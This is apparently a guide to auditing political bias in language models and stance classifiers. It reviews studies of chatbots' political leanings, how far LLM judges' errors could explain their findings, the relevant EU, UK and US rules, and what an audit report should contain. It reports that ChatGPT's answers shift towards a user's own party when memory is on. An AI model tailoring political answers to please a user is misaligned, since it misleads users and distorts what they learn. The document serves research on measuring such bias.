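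People from both parties could rate some of the same answers to find out, but the check would have to be large. If the differences between people's ratings of paired answers had a standard deviation of one point, detecting an average shift of 0.08 points would take about 1,200 pairs.

A small average can also hide large changes for a few users. In one published example, a Democratic voter in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy got a neutral answer (0) when ChatGPT had no access to memory and the most pro-Democratic rating possible (−3) when it did. A shift that large in fewer than 3% of answers would be enough to produce the average. The full distribution of changes would show whether answers shift slightly for most users or strongly for a few.

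#### The Chalmers study of Swedish texts

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. The team, led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 policy propositions with 77 writing tasks and three framings (neutral, positive and negative). Of the resulting 148,302 requests across the six models, 146,350 produced usable text. Gemini 2.5 Flash placed each text on a five-point scale from entirely in favour of the proposition to entirely against it, or marked it as a refusal.

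The researchers converted the labels to scores from +2 to −2 and averaged them for each proposition. They then measured how far each model's averages were from the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the propositions. The Social Democrats were the closest party for all six models, but no difference between parties remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The models differed more clearly from one another. GPT wrote mostly balanced texts, while Grok took more conservative positions on migration, crime and gender.

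The ranking of parties could not bear much judge error. Grok's distance from the Social Democrats was only about 0.002 points smaller than its distance from the centre-right Moderates. Each of Grok's positions averages about 77 texts, and the distance averages 97 positions. Where the two parties hold opposite views, moving one text by one point changes the difference between the distances by:

2 / (77 × 97) ≈ 0.00027

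Eight such errors among about 7,500 texts could therefore put the Moderates first. The table compares this result with others from the two studies.

| Finding | Size | Judge error that could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers move towards the user's party | About 0.08 points | One-point errors in 8% of answers, only with memory on |
| Grok is closer to the Social Democrats than to the Moderates | About 0.002 points | One-point errors in 8 of about 7,500 texts |
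| Claude is closer to the Social Democrats than to any other party | About 0.06 points | One-point errors in at least 3% of texts, all in the same direction |
| Grok is more favourable than the other models to making health and school staff report undocumented migrants | 1.25 points | Errors averaging 1.25 points per text, only for Grok |

The last finding is by far the most secure, because an ordinary judge error would affect all the models and largely cancel out.

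The absence of a clear party preference is harder to interpret. In earlier tests, language models overused "centre" and "neither". If Gemini did the same here, it would pull every model's scores towards zero and hide real preferences. The distance measure has a related weakness because parties can score −2, −1, +1 or +2, but never 0. A chatbot that always wrote balanced text would therefore come out closest to whichever party had the fewest strong positions.

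The wording of the propositions may also have affected the results. The models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. The paper's English example of a neutral request asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an argument for adoption. The judge also saw the request, so the same wording could have influenced it too. Testing each proposition alongside its reverse, and hiding the request from the judge for a sample of texts, would help separate these effects.

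Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 texts for two people to label, but this check was not complete when they released the paper. If the texts are divided evenly, there are 90 per model, so a measured accuracy of 80% for one model would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The nearest published check is in *IssueBench* (2025), which developed the method. Its judge, Llama 3.1 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" in favour (or against) counted as one label, and it almost never confused the two sides. This is encouraging, but that judge was a different model from the one Bruinsma and colleagues used, and it was working in English.

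Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), does not mention that a language model labelled the texts or that the check was unfinished.

#### Separating the judge from the model under test

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) made it easier to trace errors to the judge, a separate model that labels what the tested model writes. They gave models 4,600 posts by politicians in 23 countries and used seven prompts to ask for a position. Five prompts offered fixed answers, so they didn't need a judge. The other two asked for a reply to the post or a comment on it, which Gemma-3-27B then labelled.

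Annotators found the judge's label correct for 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. With so few texts, the margins of error are about 11 and 13 percentage points, and the check can't show whether the judge misread support more often than opposition. The annotators saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was correct, which may have made them more lenient.

The researchers used several kinds of prompt, which let them investigate cases where the results disagreed. Among 30 inconsistent cases, they found three wrong labels from the judge and 22 weak or qualified opinions, so most of the inconsistency in this small sample had causes other than judge error. The largest differences are also too large for ordinary judge error to explain. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna consistently supported 42% of posts from Russia's opposition and only 4% of those from its ruling party.

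#### Slant that a stance label misses

A chatbot can favour one side without endorsing it, for example by explaining one group's anger as a response to unfair treatment and another's as an overreaction. In *Auditing Stance Asymmetry in Generative Explanations*, Han (2026) tested for this with paired situations, such as a Black employee and a white employee each being repeatedly interrupted in meetings. Han then replaced the groups with descriptions of their roles, and in another version supplied evidence for or against an explanation.

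These changes helped to show the reason for a difference. When Han considered the other versions, the apparent difference for GPT-5.1 became less stable in 12 of the 32 sets of situations, and the reading stayed the same in the other 20.

The results also depended on how Han instructed the judge. For the same GPT-5.1 answers, the average difference between named groups was 0.94 with an older scoring method, 0.66 when the judge had to assess specific features, and 0.34 when it compared the two answers directly. The largest differences were between named groups with the older method, but between roles or when the prompt supplied evidence with the other two. Anyone reporting a shift as small as Princeton's should therefore repeat the scoring with differently worded instructions, even if two judges agree.

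### What the law requires

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process data that reveal political opinions only under a listed exception, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the data public. The EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to sensitive facts that can be inferred from other data, and has held that it applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. Labelling a named account "opposes the governing party" can therefore fall under Article 9 even when the classifier is wrong.

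The GDPR also requires accurate personal data and an impact assessment before large-scale processing of sensitive data, but it doesn't require organisations to compare error rates between political sides. The UK has kept similar rules, and according to DSIT's record, each department using Consult must complete its own assessment. In the same record, DSIT also acknowledges legal concerns about whether officials will still properly read and consider every response.

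The EU AI Act classifies systems intended to influence elections, referendums or people's voting behaviour as high-risk. A tool that only counts opinions is unlikely to qualify on that ground, but one that selects voters for persuasion might. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for certain biases and make the systems appropriately accurate. These duties were originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2, 2027, so an auditor should check the amended text to see which date applies.

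In December 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-26-04, which directs federal agencies to require truth-seeking and ideological neutrality from the language models they buy. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* presents the memorandum as official recognition of the problem of political bias. A model that writes neutral text can still be biased when it labels stances, and the memorandum prescribes no test for that.

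None of these rules specifically requires anyone to test a stance classifier for political skew. A department or newsroom could comply with all of them and still publish labels that miss one side's opinions more often than the other's. For now, such a test happens only if the organisation chooses to run it or a client or funder requires it.

### When to test again

Switching to a new version of a classifier can produce an apparent shift in opinion. In the earlier 2,000-post example, the classifier had a recall of 0.9 for "favour" and 0.8 for "against", and its labels put support at 58.5%. If a new version reversed the two recalls, the figure for the same posts would be 48.5%. Average recall is the same for both versions, so a summary score might not reveal the cause of the 10-point drop.

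Before switching to a new model version, a team can run both versions on the same posts and have people label some of the posts where the versions disagree. This comparison is possible only while the old version is still available. Bruinsma and colleagues recorded model identifiers and dates because some of the names they used, such as "GPT Chat Latest", can refer to different models over time.

Changes to the prompt or software need the same check. The Incubator for AI's *Internal i.AI contributors to ThemeFinder* tells developers to rerun the evaluations whenever they change the tool. The test of agreement and disagreement uses sensitive data held in a private government account, so outsiders can't repeat it. Publishing the results for each version would at least let them see whether recall had changed.

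New arguments and slang can also make a test out of date even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers on the disability benefits evaluation had started testing before the consultation closed, so they later checked another 200 responses to each of the 17 questions. The F1 score was 0.849, with no sign that late responses were harder to sort. A similar check for stance should report supporters and opponents separately.

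Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues for monitoring chatbots by repeatedly asking many models about a wide range of topics, while acknowledging the cost. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) is an example from one campaign. Such projects need to keep the judge fixed, or rescore old answers whenever they replace it, because otherwise a change in the results could come from either the chatbot or the judge.

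### What an audit report should contain

DSIT's record of Consult is more open than most but has important gaps. It includes the tool's purpose, a description of the human review and the model's name, GPT-4o. But under "model version" it gives the version of the programming interface, which doesn't identify the exact model. It also gives no error rates by stance, no margin of error for the 85% agreement and no date for a new test. The checklist below lists what a reader should look for and what to doubt if an item is missing.

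| Item | What the report should state | What to doubt if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Who relies on the labels, and whether they act on single texts or only on totals | Whether the audit measured the errors that matter. Errors that cancel out in a total can still harm individuals. |
| Target wording | The exact target, the label definitions and the full prompt | Whether "favour" means support for the policy, concern about the problem or just a positive tone |
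| Model version | The exact model, its settings and the dates it was used | Whether the classifier that passed the test produced the published labels |
| Test texts | Their source, dates and language, the number for each side and stance, and whether annotators worked without seeing the model's answers | Whether the scores apply to the texts being counted, and whether the reference labels are independent |
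| Gaps with intervals | Recall for each stance on each political side, the share of texts left without a stance, and margins of error | Whether good overall accuracy hides a skew, or a reported gap is only chance |
| Correction applied | The totals before and after correction, and the size of the random sample behind it | Whether classifier errors created or hid the published majority, trend or difference |
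| Human review | What reviewers saw, how many labels they changed and in which direction, and whether they came from different political sides | Whether they caught errors or simply approved what the model had chosen |
| Retest date | The date of the next test, and the changes to the model, prompt or topic that would bring it forward | Whether the results still describe the classifier in use |
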